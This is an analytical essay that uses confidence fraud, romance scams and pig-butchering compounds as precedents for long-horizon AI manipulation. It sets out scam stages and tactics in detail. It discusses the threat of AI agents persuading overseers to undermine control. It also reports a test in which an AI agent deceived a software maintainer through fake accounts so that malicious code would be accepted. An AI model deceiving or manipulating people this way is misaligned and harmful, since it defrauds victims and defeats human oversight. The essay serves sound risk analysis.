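# Confidence fraud, romance scams and social engineering as precedents for long-horizon AI manipulation

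## Confidence fraud and why it is compared with AI manipulation

In confidence fraud, the fraudster first wins a person's trust, and the person then willingly hands over money, access or help. Examples include romance scams, fake investment schemes and calls from someone pretending to work in a company's IT department. The person approached is a target, and a target who pays or acts becomes a victim. Some of these frauds take months, and they interest people who study the risks of artificial intelligence because an AI system that can keep up a conversation for that long could in principle do the same thing. Long-horizon manipulation is the broader term for influence with a hidden aim that, over days, weeks or longer, leads a person to do something they would otherwise refuse to do.

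### How it differs from theft and from quick scams

Confidence fraud gets its name from the 1849 arrest of a New York swindler called Thompson. According to an abstract by Jean Braucher and Barak Orbach, reproduced in Public Citizen's *Braucher & Orbach Article on Scamming*, Thompson approached strangers on the street, talked with them briefly and asked whether they had enough confidence in him to lend him a watch until the next day. A few did. Later writers portrayed him as a genius, but Braucher and Orbach think he was a clumsy thief whose limitations make him a good illustration of this kind of fraud. He asked openly for the confidence that more skilful swindlers gain without mentioning it.

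*The Title is Affeer'd* (Hyde, 2023) traces how the common law slowly came to cover this kind of taking. Larceny at first meant taking goods by violence or stealth, without the owner's consent. Courts later extended it to goods obtained by a trick, but only where the owner meant to part with possession and not with ownership. A liar who persuaded someone to give up ownership had committed no larceny, and an English statute of 1757 created the offence of false pretences to fill the gap. On that reading, Thompson committed larceny, since the owners expected their watches back, while someone who sells a pensioner worthless shares obtains the money by false pretences.

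The two offences can be hard to tell apart. In a North Carolina case that Hyde discusses, the perpetrators packed about $10,000 of electronics into the box of an $89 child's car seat and paid for the car seat at a self-checkout. Hyde would call this larceny under the old categories because the store had agreed to sell only a car seat, but the state's Court of Appeals let convictions for both offences stand.

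Confidence fraud is a useful comparison for AI manipulation because the deceived person performs the decisive act. Locks, passwords and signature rules don't stop the fraud, even though they work as designed, because that person is authorized to get past them.

Quick scams also rely on the victim's consent, but the fraudster seeks it at once. *Victim as a Service* (2025), a paper about systems that pose as victims in order to study fraudsters, distinguishes low-interaction scams, such as fake prize notices and parcel fees, from pig-butchering, in which a fraudster builds a friendship or romance online and then steers the victim to a fake investment platform. Pig-butchering takes far more effort, and a single victim can lose tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars to it. The difference between quick and slow scams is one of degree. *Love as Bait* (Schokkenbroek and Snaphaan, 2025) reviewed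 50 studies of online romance scams and found that some scams lasted only days, most lasted several months and extreme cases lasted up to eight years. Quick scams deny the target time to think, while in long ones the fraudster uses the time to build trust and often invents an emergency at the end to rush the target.

### The general sequence

Researchers divide long frauds into different numbers of stages. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) uses three, called hook, line and sinker. Schokkenbroek and Snaphaan use nine, and one of the ten earlier models they compared had sixteen. Six stages cover most of the process: selection, contact, trust-building, test, extraction and exit.

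A fraudster joins an online forum for amateur astronomers under the name Daniel and writes to 400 members, most of whom ignore him. This is the *contact*. *Selection* began when he picked a forum with many retired professionals, and it continues as he drops everyone who rarely answers, doubts him or seems to have no savings. After a week, ten people are left, including Ruth, a retired surveyor who lives alone. Real operations sort people in much the same way. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that workers had to collect a target's age, job, family background and investment experience in the first few conversations, and that the team then decided whether to go on.

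*Trust-building* takes Daniel two months. He and Ruth exchange messages every day, mostly about telescopes, and he remembers to ask about her sister's operation. Early on, he moves the conversation to a private messaging app. *Tainted Love* (Bilz, Shepherd and Johnson, 2023), a systematic review of research on romance fraud, describes how this move takes the conversation out of reach of the dating site's detection systems, while the fraudster passes it off as a sign of closeness.

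The next stage is the *test*. Daniel mentions a trading site that he uses. Ruth puts in £300 and a week later withdraws £340, which arrives in her bank account. Swindlers have long called such a payment a convincer, a small, real gain that they give the target early on as proof that the scheme pays. Ruth has now checked the scheme as a sensible person would, and Daniel has learnt that she will act on his suggestions. In romance fraud, the target tends to be the one who pays at this stage. According to Bilz and colleagues, the fraudster may start with a small request to find out whether the target will part with money at all. The pattern does not depend on romance or friendship. *Anansi* (2026), a study of job scams that arrive by text message, describes victims who complete 20 to 40 online review tasks, see "earnings" on a screen and learn that they must deposit cryptocurrency before they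 can withdraw. The fraudsters return the first small deposits with a profit.

During *extraction*, Ruth transfers £40,000 over three weeks. When she tries to withdraw some of it, the site requires a tax payment first. *Exit* follows when she has nothing left to send, and Daniel stops replying. In other cases the victim works out what has happened, or the fraudster returns posing as someone who offers to recover the lost money for a fee.

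The stages don't always occur in the order listed. Schokkenbroek and Snaphaan found that most earlier models were linear, but that fraudsters in the case evidence went back to affection and reassurance whenever a victim began to doubt. If Ruth had hesitated over the £40,000, Daniel would have gone back to talking about telescopes for a fortnight. This matters for any comparison with software, because a system that could only follow a fixed script would lose many of the victims a human fraudster keeps.

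### AI systems that need people

A language model is a program that has learnt from large amounts of text to continue a passage with plausible next words. Developers turn it into a chatbot by training it further to follow instructions and keep a consistent persona. It does not need feelings to sound warm because, as Gressel and colleagues explain, it learns the language patterns people associate with empathy from fiction and recorded dialogue. An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with memory and tools, so that it can pursue a goal over many steps. Unlike an ordinary chatbot, which waits for the next message, an agent can send the first email and write again if no reply comes.

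Confidence fraud is compared with AI manipulation because of a worry about AI agents with aims their operators do not share. Such an agent may need an engineer to approve a piece of code, an administrator to grant access, a stranger to send money or an employee to keep silent about something odd in the logs. If it cannot force that person to act, it might persuade them instead, perhaps slowly. Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026), in *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control*, call the general threat "persuasion undermining control". They point out that research on AI control, which designs safeguards for getting useful work out of a possibly hostile system, tends to treat the human reviewer as scarce but reliable, and seldom as someone the system might try to influence. They also expect that firmly held opinions will take many conversations to shift, which makes long-running frauds a relevant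 precedent.

Specialists disagree about how serious the risk of AI manipulation is. Levy and colleagues asked eight researchers to judge several ways it might happen. Those who gave low estimates stressed how hard it would be to evade monitoring and coordinate many copies of a system over a long period. Those who gave high estimates mostly assumed that the system had already overcome those obstacles, and considered how persuasive it would then be. Eight people are too few to establish a probability, but their answers show that much of the disagreement is about time and detection more than persuasiveness.

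### AI as a tool and AI as the deceiver

People often confuse two cases. In the first, criminals use AI as a tool. A person chooses the aim, a model writes or translates the messages, and the person keeps the money. In the second, an AI system deceives people for its own ends. Holden Karnofsky observes in *AI could defeat all of us combined* (Cold Takes) that many people who hear of dangerous AI think at once of humans misusing it and find the second case hard to take seriously. In *Why would AI aim to defeat humanity*, also on Cold Takes, he argues that a system could acquire harmful aims even if its builders meant well. His argument concerns future, more powerful systems, and many people reject it. Establishing the second case requires evidence both that an AI system can deceive over a long period and that it would, whereas in the first case the criminal supplies the intent.

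Testimony from scam compounds, the guarded sites where many workers commit online fraud under managers and quotas, is evidence of how people use AI as a tool for manipulation. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 34 insiders about AI from late 2024 into 2025, and all of them reported using ChatGPT daily. Experiments in which researchers instruct a model to win someone's trust are relevant both to this use and to models that might manipulate people on their own initiative, because they measure what a model can do in either case. In an experiment by Gressel and colleagues, 46% of 22 volunteers (about ten people) installed a harmless app at the request of a disguised language model after a week of chatting, compared with 18% (about four) for human partners. The experiment did not test whether a model would attempt this unasked.

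Evidence of whether AI systems deceive on their own initiative comes from agents that nobody told to deceive, though such cases can be hard to separate from deception that people directed. In July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a software maintainer to accept malicious code. The agent chose to deceive in pursuit of a goal the testers had set. The older record of human fraud is evidence of how targets behave once someone patient and dishonest has their attention, which is relevant whether or not a person directed the AI to deceive. It is not evidence of what an AI system would want.

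### Four quantities

The compliance rate, the share of people who did what the fraudster asked, means little unless we know which people were counted. If only Ruth pays, Daniel's rate is 1 in 10 among the people he worked on and 1 in 400 among those he wrote to. Both figures are correct, though the first is forty times the second.

Next to it stands the cost of working on one target. Say Daniel spends 60 hours on each of his ten people and values an hour at £5. Each costs him £300. A target is worth the effort if

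*p* × *G* > *c*,

where *p* is the chance that the target pays, *G* the sum he can expect from one who does and *c* the cost of the attempt. For the ten, *p* × *G* is 0.1 × £40,000, or £4,000, far above £300. For the 390 people he dropped, suppose the chance is 1 in 1,000 and the likely sum £5,000. The expected return is then £5, and he is right to leave them alone. If software brought the cost down to £2 a head, he would pursue all of them, although it had made him no more persuasive. The insiders in the study by Gressel and colleagues named cost as the main barrier to full automation: when they spoke, trafficked workers were still cheaper than paid access to the models.

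Daniel's rate of 1 in 10 also depends on his freedom to choose targets. He could discard 390 people at no loss. An AI agent that needs one particular change approved may face the only two engineers with authority to approve it, and they may be busy, sceptical and trained to look for trouble. A compliance rate from a hand-picked group does not apply to them. The agent does have Daniel's freedom when any one of a thousand people would serve its purpose.

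The last factor is the time before discovery. Daniel earns nothing substantial for about nine weeks, and Ruth's sister or her bank could stop the fraud in any of those weeks. If the risk of discovery is 5% a week, he has a 63% chance of lasting nine weeks. If it is 20% a week, his chance falls to 13%. A slow approach is therefore worthwhile only where nobody is looking closely, and an AI agent whose employer logs and reads its messages may have much less time than a stranger on a private app.

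### Kinds of evidence and their biases

No single kind of source provides all four numbers, and each is biased in its own way. Insiders know the work firsthand, but professional swindlers boast, and people who took part under coercion have reason to play down what they did. The evidence also depends on which insiders are interviewed. Of the 145 in the study by Gressel and colleagues, 115 were low-level workers, mostly survivors of trafficking, whereas senior staff handled the extraction. Court files and incident reports rest on documents and on testimony that someone has challenged, but they cover only the schemes that came to light.

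Victims can describe how the deception felt, but they reconstruct it afterwards, knowing how it ended. Research on romance fraud relies heavily on their accounts. None of the ten earlier models that Schokkenbroek and Snaphaan compared drew directly on offenders.

Complaint statistics cover many more people, but they miss victims who are too ashamed to report. They also don't include a reliable count of everyone the scammers approached. According to Schokkenbroek and Snaphaan, Dutch authorities registered 494 online romance scams in 2023, of which 264 (53%) involved a financial loss. That percentage should not be read as the success rate of romance fraud, because people who delete the first message rarely report it.

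Controlled tests do count the people who refuse, but ethics rules limit researchers to small, harmless requests, and installing an app is a much smaller step than sending £40,000. Experiments with language models have the same limit and tend to be small. In the main study by Gressel and colleagues, 32 people enrolled and ten left before the end. Reports on what AI agents have done of their own accord come mostly from the companies that build them and the institutes that test them. These organisations decide what to publish, and they can't report deceptions they didn't notice.

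## What con men said about the big-store swindle

In the early twentieth century, American swindlers set up fake betting shops and brokerages, which they called big stores, and staffed them with accomplices to deceive one customer at a time. Most of what we know about big stores from the swindlers' side comes from David Maurer, a linguist at the University of Louisville who collected criminal slang. The con men's slang made little sense without an account of their work, so Maurer (1940) gave one for general readers in *The Big Con*.

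### Maurer and his informants

Maurer got his facts little by little by talking to professional con men, not by going undercover. One of them half-jokingly suggested the book after going through his files. According to CrimeReads' *David Maurer the Dean of Criminal Language*, he never paid for information, though he sent imprisoned informants small sums for tobacco and magazines. They therefore had little financial reason to invent stories. Biblio-excerptise's *The American Confidence Man*, a reader's notes on the 1974 revision of the book, quotes him as saying that he first worked out who the good professionals were. Successful con men would still be inclined to inflate their takings, tidy up their plots and make their victims look foolish, and they had little reason to dwell on the travellers who turned them down.

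A later memoir shows the problem. Joseph "Yellow Kid" Weil, one of the con men in Maurer's book, told his life story to the writer W. T. Brannon, who warned readers that he had written mainly to entertain and had presented Weil as Weil portrayed himself (Brannon, 1948).

Maurer left out material that might harm working con men or prominent victims, withheld the names of corrupt officials and credited some episodes to men who were already dead. He maintained that these changes did not affect the general principles. Nobody can check that claim now, because he destroyed most of his interview transcripts in the months before he died in 1981. His book is good evidence of how a swindle was supposed to go, but much weaker evidence of how often it worked.

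Two earlier accounts come from people with different motives. Len Reamey, who worked for Lou Blonger's gang in Denver, described its fake stock exchange to the prosecutor Philip Van Cise, and *Anatomy Of A Con* retells what he said. J. Frank Norfleet, a Texas rancher who lost a fortune to another gang, published his own story in 1924. Both accounts match Maurer's on the main steps, but Reamey's is less flattering to the trade. Maurer wrote that con men never used violence to take a victim's money. In Reamey's account, an armed man followed whoever was carrying the cash, to prevent robbery and to stop his own colleagues from stealing it.

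### From green goods to the big store

The green-goods game was an older and simpler swindle. A swindler offered counterfeit banknotes at a fraction of their face value, showed the buyer genuine notes as samples, then switched the buyer's parcel for one full of worthless paper. In another version, which Luc Sante describes in his introduction to the 1999 reprint of Maurer's book, the swindler sold a machine that supposedly produced banknotes. The buyer could not easily complain to the police without admitting that he had tried to buy forged money. The game needed little staging, but the swindler could take only the money the buyer had brought.

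Maurer traced the big store to Ben Marks, who ran a crooked card game on the streets of Cheyenne, Wyoming, after the railway arrived in 1867. Marks opened a shop with attractive goods in the window, all priced at a dollar, but he never sold them. He steered customers to his card tables instead. By about 1900, other swindlers were running "fight stores". An accomplice posing as a millionaire's resentful secretary said he had bribed his employer's boxer to lose in the tenth round, and invited the victim to bet on the opponent. In the sixth round the opponent collapsed with blood spurting from his mouth, and a fake doctor pronounced him dead. Everyone fled to avoid arrest over an illegal and apparently fatal fight, and the victim left his money behind.

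Swindlers took larger sums as their staging became more elaborate. Maurer's informants remembered taking $25 to $200 from a card-game victim, and remembered $5,000 as an excellent result in the early fight stores. In the pay-off, a later swindle built around fixed horse races, takings started at $10,000 and often reached $100,000, according to a glossary entry of Maurer's that Afflictor reprints. Sante explains that the big con brought in more because it sent the victim home to fetch more money. The swindlers had to convince him thoroughly before he left, because he had to keep believing in the scheme while he was away from them and talking to his banker.

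### The ten stages

Maurer listed ten stages of the big con, each with its own slang name. In West Hawaii Today's *When swindlers worked the Big Con on stock investors* (2013), the historian Amy Reading describes how a gang led by Joe Furey used most of them to swindle Norfleet in November 1919. The gang used the rag, the version of the big con that involved a stock exchange.

The gang began by *putting the mark up*, which meant finding and investigating a victim, or "mark". Reno Hamlin eavesdropped in station queues and read hotel registers over the counter. Gizmodo's *How to Spot a Sucker from 50 Paces*, an extract from Reading's book about the case, describes the mark Hamlin wanted as a self-made man from a smaller place who was travelling alone and could raise $20,000 to $50,000 within a day or two. Someone richer might have passed the deal to his accountants, and a local man could have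 asked his own banker.

*Playing the con* meant winning the mark's trust. Norfleet, aged 54, was in Dallas to sell land. Hamlin, dressed as a countryman, praised a load of mules that turned out to be Norfleet's and offered to buy a similar load. He then introduced W. B. Spencer as a possible buyer for the land. Spencer seemed barely interested at first, but by the next day he was keen and had persuaded Norfleet to share his hotel room. Texas Standard's *Norfleet the Texas Rancher Who Kept on Coming* recounts that Norfleet later said nowhere was as lonely as a big city for a man of his upbringing.

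The next step was *roping the mark*, the transfer of his trust to the "insideman" who would run the swindle. Norfleet felt something in his chair in a hotel lobby and found a wallet full of business papers. He and Spencer returned it to its owner, "J. B. Stetson", an alias of Furey's. Norfleet believed he had found this man by accident, and the man now owed him a favour.

Furey could then *tell him the tale*. He claimed to trade for a secret group of Wall Street firms that moved share prices at will and told him of each move in advance by coded telegram. The tale was meant to explain how a large profit could be certain and why it had to be kept secret.

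The *convincer* was the proof that the scheme made money. Norfleet had refused a $100 reward for the wallet, so Furey offered to invest the money for him and came back twenty minutes later with $800. Over the following days the men traded from Furey's room, and Norfleet's supposed profits reached $28,000. Then a man posing as the secretary of the exchange burst in and said that Norfleet was not a member and must forfeit his winnings unless he could show he had the cash to cover his trades.

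That demand led to the *breakdown*, in which the gang found out that Norfleet could raise exactly $20,000. They then *put him on the send*, meaning they sent him home for the money. Because a victim might change his mind at home, Spencer went with him and ate dinner at the ranch while Norfleet saw his banker. In Denver the victim travelled alone, with instructions to tell no one and to send a telegram saying only that he had finished his business.

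*Taking off the touch* was the theft itself. Norfleet didn't notice his money disappear, and he understood what had happened only when Furey failed to meet him the next morning. The Denver gang preferred to stage a blunder in which the victim's companion placed an order to buy shares when he should have sold, the price fell, and everyone's money seemed to be gone. The victim could then blame bad luck or his companion's foolishness.

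*Blowing him off* got the victim out of the way. The Denver gang put him on a train to San Francisco with a promise to win the money back, then used telegrams to send him to Chicago, New York and finally home to wait. The last stage, the *fix*, was protection from the law. The gang bribed police and politicians in advance and left residents alone, because a local victim might have political connections. If a visitor complained, corrupt officers showed him around town and confused him while the manager got the guilty men off the streets.

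Five men worked on Norfleet, and the steps suggest they needed one to two weeks. Texas Co-op Power puts his total loss, over more than one round, at $45,000. He was also $90,000 in debt.

### Why the convincer worked

According to Reading, con men held that no victim could resist the convincer. Norfleet had seen money come back, as Ruth did with her £340. The $800 he was paid ruled out a petty thief who would have run off with the first $100. But he could not tell from it whether he was dealing with a genuine insider or a gang that expected to take $20,000, because either would have paid him.

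A useful test would have needed someone outside the gang's control, such as a Dallas banker who knew the exchange was fake. Fake trading platforms, the modern equivalent of the big store, exploit the same weakness, because the fraudster controls the balance on the screen as completely as Furey controlled the exchange.

### How the victim became an accomplice

All three big-con games that Maurer described offered a dishonest profit. In the wire, a supposedly disloyal telegraph manager held back race results long enough for the victim to bet on a horse that had already won. In the pay-off, the victim joined a plot to cheat a racing syndicate. The dishonesty explained why the profit was certain, and it gave the victim a reason to keep the plan from his wife, lawyer and banker, the people most likely to stop him.

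The victim's complicity also protected the swindlers afterwards. Maurer wrote that a victim who wanted to prosecute almost had to confess to criminal intentions, and that con men and police agreed that about 90% of victims never complained. That figure is an impression, even though two opposed groups shared it, because nobody had a list of the victims who stayed silent. Embarrassment may account for some of the silence. The Christian Science Monitor's *A victim turns the tables on con men* mentions humiliation as well as fear of the law.

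In the Denver script, the victim had to do very little to become an accomplice. If he hesitated over a trade, his companion agreed for both of them. When the insideman filled out credit orders with the two men's initials swapped, the companion pointed out the error but said there was no time to correct it. If the victim let it pass, he had handed in a false document. Weeks later, the error gave the exchange a reason to reject his bank deposit and demand cash.

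### Consoling the victim

The sociologist Erving Goffman, in *On Cooling the Mark Out* (1952), asked why a gang would leave a man behind to comfort someone it had just robbed. The practical reason was that an angry victim might go to the police or come after the swindlers. Goffman thought the anger had less to do with the money than with the victim's picture of himself. By joining the scheme, the victim had committed himself to believing he was shrewd, and when it collapsed he had no excuse ready. The man left behind, called the "cooler", gave him one so that he could accept the loss and go home quietly.

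Goffman described several ways for the cooler to calm the victim, most of which he also saw in offices, shops and courtships. The cooler can let the victim shout until he is tired. He can stall, so that the victim gets used to the loss before he is sure of it. The telegrams from Denver had this effect. He can offer a second chance or a lesser role, as when a rejected lover becomes a friend. He can also agree to keep up appearances, so that nobody else learns of the failure. A cooler who had befriended the victim had a natural reason to stay with him. Patterson Smith's *The Literature of Fraud and Swindling* adds that the cooler might pose as a fellow victim, and that victims sometimes paid more in the hope of recovering their losses.

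Goffman took his facts about con men largely from Maurer's book, so his paper doesn't independently confirm what Maurer reported. He added an explanation of why con men try to send their victims home quietly. The Norfleet case fits it, because Norfleet instead publicised the swindle and hunted the gang across the continent, and several of its members went to jail.

### Whether only greedy people fell for it

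Maurer repeated the con men's maxim that you can't cheat an honest man. He thought a con man prospered only because his victim was fundamentally dishonest. The games give this claim some support, since a person who refused any crooked profit would have dropped out when he heard the tale.

But the claim suited the con men who made it. Goffman observed that a con man protects himself from remorse by thinking of his victim as a fool with criminal leanings and too little talent to act on them. The con men also drew on a selected group of victims, since they offered a dishonest profit and everyone who completed the game had accepted it. That does not show how the same men would have responded to a sick friend who needed money, and romance fraudsters find many of their victims with appeals of that kind.

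Norfleet's case fits neither side well. He had banned gambling from the ranch he managed. In his memoir, *Norfleet* (1924), he recalls that he made Furey describe the wallet before he returned it, and that he turned down the reward. According to the memoir, when a man at the exchange asked him to leave because he was not a member, he told the others he wanted to drop out. Spencer answered that he would place all the orders and that Norfleet need only take part financially, and Norfleet agreed. He had good reason to present himself as honest, but even in his own account he went on to profit from prices he believed a secret group was rigging.

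A narrower claim still holds. The big con needed someone who would go along with a doubtful scheme after people he trusted had done so, and many respectable people would. Pride may have mattered as much as greed. Con men, Reading thinks, appealed to investors who saw themselves as alert to opportunity, and CrimeReads reports that con men believed intelligent victims were quicker to see what they stood to gain.

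### The people who walked away

None of these accounts gives a compliance rate. The stories would be much the same whether a gang fleeced one in three of the travellers it approached or one in three hundred. The accounts also don't show how often the supposedly irresistible convincer failed, because a man who kept his $800 and left had no reason to write a memoir. One refusal was recorded by accident. According to The Fayette County Record, a California businessman read about Norfleet in the newspaper, recognised a scheme the gang had tried on him and called the police, who caught two of its members.

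We can't work out what a victim was worth without knowing about the failed attempts, but we can see that each victim took a lot of labour. If five men spent two weeks on Norfleet, they worked a combined 70 days, and the $45,000 comes to about $640 per day of work before bribes and hotel bills. If three other targets had each occupied all five men for a week before backing out, the total would rise to 175 days and the return would fall to about $257 a day, still a very large sum in 1919.

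Some gangs used far more people. Sante describes several dozen unemployed con men posing as a roomful of customers. A gang could save money by packing up the store between victims and sharing it among many ropers. CrimeReads' *The Evolution and Art of the Big Con* describes a two-man version in which the victim never saw the trading room, but it was much harder to pull off. Most of the accomplices were there to talk and look convincing. In an online fraud, a language model that could write as the broker, the clerk and the fellow investor would cut the cost of these accomplices. The gang would still need people to bribe the police or to go home with the victim and keep him from changing his mind.

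## What scam-compound workers report about pig-butchering

A big-store gang used five men to defraud a single rancher. The scam compounds of Southeast Asia have hundreds of staff writing to thousands of people, but they still have one person befriend the victim and another take the money. Outsiders know this mainly from workers who got out. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders and five victims between 2022 and 2025. Journalists and an AI company have since published material from the operations' own files and chatbot accounts, so parts of what the workers said can now be checked.

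### Who the workers were

The insiders included 115 low-level workers, most of them trafficking survivors, and 30 others, among them team leaders, compound managers, smugglers, money launderers and AI specialists. The researchers found them through charities, survivor networks and existing contacts in the region, and spoke only to people who were physically safe and mentally stable. The five victims came from a Chinese peer-support group.

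This way of recruiting interviewees favours people who suffered, because someone who took the job knowingly, earned well and stayed has little reason to contact an anti-trafficking charity. Former workers may also face prosecution for fraud, so they have a motive to stress that they were forced. For safety, the researchers took notes instead of recording the interviews, and they sometimes worked through interpreters. Two of them sorted a shared set of interviews into themes and mostly agreed (0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). Their agreement does not show whether the workers' accounts were accurate.

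Most interviewees knew far more about befriending victims than about taking their money. One said, "I do not know how they cheat the money," since another team took over the account once the relationship was stable. Information about the last phase therefore comes from senior interviewees, victims and what junior staff overheard.

### Mass contact and sorting

According to the workers, bosses bought phone numbers and identity documents in bulk from data brokers. Workers used these to open accounts and sent first messages, such as a text that seemed meant for someone else. They then sorted the people who replied, looking for signs of loneliness as well as savings.

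Workers moved promising targets to an encrypted app. A worker from a compound in Sihanoukville, Cambodia, described persuading targets to delete their dating apps to show that both sides were serious. The real reason was that the compound would soon replace the profile the target had first seen.

*Four days to make victims fall in love* (2026), an investigation by the Associated Press and the television programme *Frontline*, follows Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, an Indian man whom traffickers took to a compound in Myanmar. He posed as Ella, a 28-year-old from Singapore. Records he smuggled out indicate that he targeted some 50,000 people in at least 17 countries in one month, using software that let him run dozens of profiles at once.

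He said that he chatted with more than 100 people on a typical shift. If he had started 100 new conversations every day for a month, he would have talked with about 3,000 people, or 6% of the 50,000. His instructions allowed four days per victim, and if each conversation lasted that long, he would have talked with closer to 750, or 1.5%. Neither percentage is a compliance rate, because neither measures how many people paid. They do suggest that a compound worker, like Daniel on the astronomy forum, spends his effort on the few people left after nearly everyone else has dropped out.

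### Friendship from a script

In the second phase, the worker writes to the target every day about meals, work, hobbies and sleep. Much of the text is ready-made. A Malaysian survivor of a compound in Myawaddy, on Myanmar's border with Thailand, told Gressel and colleagues that workers only had to copy and paste, though they also had lessons in giving a target "emotional value" and in a popular personality test.

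In the playbook the researchers analysed, the worker often shows concern by giving instructions, such as telling the target to put down the phone and eat, or to go to bed. These messages get the target used to following small directions, and the worker learns from them when the target is alone or tired. Later, the worker invents a tragedy that resembles the target's own, hints at wealth from investing and talks of a future together.

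Managers chose the invented characters with some care. One survivor played a successful woman in her thirties who worked in the beauty industry, because most men would ask few questions about that trade and she would seem not to need their money. Several people could share a character. In one all-male team that posed as soldiers, anyone who had to make a video call used a particular laptop with face-swapping software. Another group supplied photographs on request, so that a character who claimed to be at the beach could send a picture of it within minutes.

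A brief video call can settle a target's doubts. AP's *Two victims on opposite sides of the global scam industry* (2026) describes Chris Colocousis, a divorced man in his sixties from Massachusetts. On a call with "Eliza", he noticed small bags under her eyes and took them as a sign that she was real. He lost $400,000 and still doesn't know who she was or whether ChatGPT wrote her messages.

Gressel and colleagues report that this phase lasts weeks or months, whereas Koorimannil had four days to make someone fall in love. The two accounts may describe different compounds, or the four days may have covered only the first attachment, not everything before a large payment. Either way, if his shift lasted twelve hours and he had 100 conversations, he could spend about seven minutes a day on each person, or half an hour over four days, compared with the 60 hours Daniel spent on Ruth.

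When a target resisted, workers changed their approach. One of the five victims refused several times to invest and told the fraudster that it was risky. The fraudster praised the victim's caution and apologised for causing discomfort. He then suggested that the victim help manage the fraudster's own account and decide how much of the fraudster's money to put in. Then he returned to describing their life together, and the victim gradually gave in. Furey had similarly offered to invest Norfleet's $100 reward for him. In both cases the target watched the scheme make money before risking any.

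Maurer's con men presented winning trust as a rare gift. The compounds win it using workers who had never done such work, often did not want to be there and in some cases could not speak the target's language. A script and a few weeks of training are apparently enough, which makes it more plausible that a language model could do the same work. But the workers' accounts contain no evidence that a script would win over a particular person whom the compound could not replace with another target.

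### The handover and the taking of money

When a target agrees to invest, the worker hands the account to a manager or another team. Of the 145 insiders, 127 described systematic handovers of this kind. The big con also had a handover, from the roper to the insideman, but the victim had to meet a stranger and learn to trust him. In a compound, the new operator can take over the existing account, so the victim keeps writing to the same name and photograph.

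The senior operator introduces the victim to a fake investment platform. A worker in Sihanoukville heard from his team leader that a copy of such a platform cost a little over $200 on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, including source code and versions for phones and tablets.

The next stage resembles Ruth's case. The victim makes small gains, which they can often withdraw, and the operator then presses them to invest more before an opportunity closes. Besides inventing fees, the operator may blame a failed withdrawal on a frozen account or a system error and demand money to fix the problem.

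Insiders said senior staff handle this phase because it is short and a mistake can waste weeks of preparation. The operator also has to improvise when the victim objects, keep the platform's false figures consistent, and arrange for the money to disappear.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), which has no link to the interviews, describes a similar handover in a case OpenAI named Operation Date Bait. A network very likely based in Cambodia used ChatGPT accounts that OpenAI later closed. It advertised a fake dating agency on social media to Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. An AI chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist asked each man what kind of woman he wanted and sent him to the messaging app Telegram. There, human workers and automated replies continued the flirtation until the "receptionist" passed him to a "mentor", who pressed him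 to complete a series of paid tasks, each costing him more than the last.

For the final demand, the scammers had ChatGPT write daily reports that listed each victim with a "kill" value, the scammers' estimate of how much more they could take. After the last payment, they blocked the victim and marked the case as closed. OpenAI inferred from their messages that they might have been handling hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day, but it could not verify either figure. The scammers had less reason to lie in these internal reports than in an interview, although staff who report to a violent boss may well exaggerate their results.

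### One division's staff

Gressel and colleagues mapped the staff of one division of a company in Myanmar. About 260 of its roughly 300 people (87%) worked on contact and trust-building, and the other 40 or so handled extraction, strategy, money laundering and the technical systems. The researchers worked this out from insiders' accounts, including floor plans that trafficking victims drew from memory, and checked the numbers with people from the division's personnel department.

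Their paper's summary applies the 87% to scam labour in general, but the figure comes from this one division. Another insider described a company of about 100 people in teams of twelve, and nobody has published a similar breakdown for that company. The share could be quite different in a compound that buys its targets' details or leaves the laundering to an outside firm.

Even so, these proportions suggest that most of the work lies in getting victims ready to invest. Some 260 people did this, and fewer than 40 senior staff were enough to deal with all the victims they produced. Software that did the work of the 260 would remove most of the wage bill. It would also send more victims to the senior staff, who would soon have more than they could handle unless the gang trained others or automated that phase too.

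### What the workers used AI for

In late 2024, the researchers began asking interviewees about AI. All 34 insiders they asked used ChatGPT daily, and 30 mentioned reaching it through a VPN, which disguises a user's location. Managers told them to avoid Chinese models for fear that the Chinese government was watching.

The workers used ChatGPT mainly to improve rough drafts, perhaps in the style of an upper-class professional; to translate messages into languages such as Arabic, Spanish and French; and to suggest replies to a victim's recent messages, which they pasted in. One worker who spoke no English preferred ChatGPT to older translation software because it could write in different emotional tones.

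Fewer than 35% of the 34 interviewees described compounds that had gone further. Managers handed out collections of prompts that had worked well with the model, and a few teams tried having one person supervise several AI-written conversations at once. Some workers said that bots sent the greetings and people took over when somebody replied. No interviewee described a system that ran the whole trust-building phase or the entire fraud by itself.

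Specialised software has made the routine smoother. *Deceptive by Design* (Di Girolamo, 2026), a report for the security non-profit C4ADS, examined two sets of tools that scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines had used. One, KT Smart Translation, translates chats in more than 100 languages and lets a Chinese-speaking supervisor read them in Chinese. It also includes a role-play chatbot, built on OpenAI's GPT-4, that stores facts a worker enters about a profession and uses them to suggest replies. This could help a worker with little schooling pass as an engineer or a surgeon.

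The other set came from the company 007TG. One of its programs, SCRM Champion, puts 15 messaging and social media services on one screen, suggests or sends replies, and can pass a target from one worker to the next. Its developers also planned a feature for checking whether a colleague had already written to the same person. Di Girolamo learnt about these functions from the software, its advertising and a job advertisement for a programmer. These sources are good evidence of what the tools could do, or what their makers wanted them to do, but not of how often workers used each function. In December 2025, 007TG announced that it was closing and blamed hackers.

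OpenAI banned three accounts after hearing from the AP reporters, but such bans have limited effect when the software can use several AI providers. Another 007TG program, CloudSeven, has code to connect to more than 20 model families and providers, so a user who loses access to one can switch to another.

In 2024 and 2025, when model prices were falling, the insiders considered trafficked workers cheaper than paid access to the models. By early 2026, however, at least one operation, the Date Bait network, was paying for an automated receptionist, a chatbot that handled first contact. It still used people for the later pressure and the final demand.

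Criminals can leave that last phase to an experienced colleague, but an AI agent deceiving an engineer for its own purposes would have to make the decisive request itself. The compounds provide little evidence of how well a model would do this. The seven-day experiment by Gressel and colleagues doesn't provide much either, because its only request was that people install a harmless app.

### Forced labour

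Trafficked labour is cheap because the workers can't leave. Gressel and colleagues heard of violence against people who missed quotas and of inflated charges that kept workers in debt. One worker had to pay for "breathing seaside air". A team leader told another worker that he could not stop scamming because the company had spent so much to bring him to Cambodia. One family paid $40,000 to get a relative out of Myanmar.

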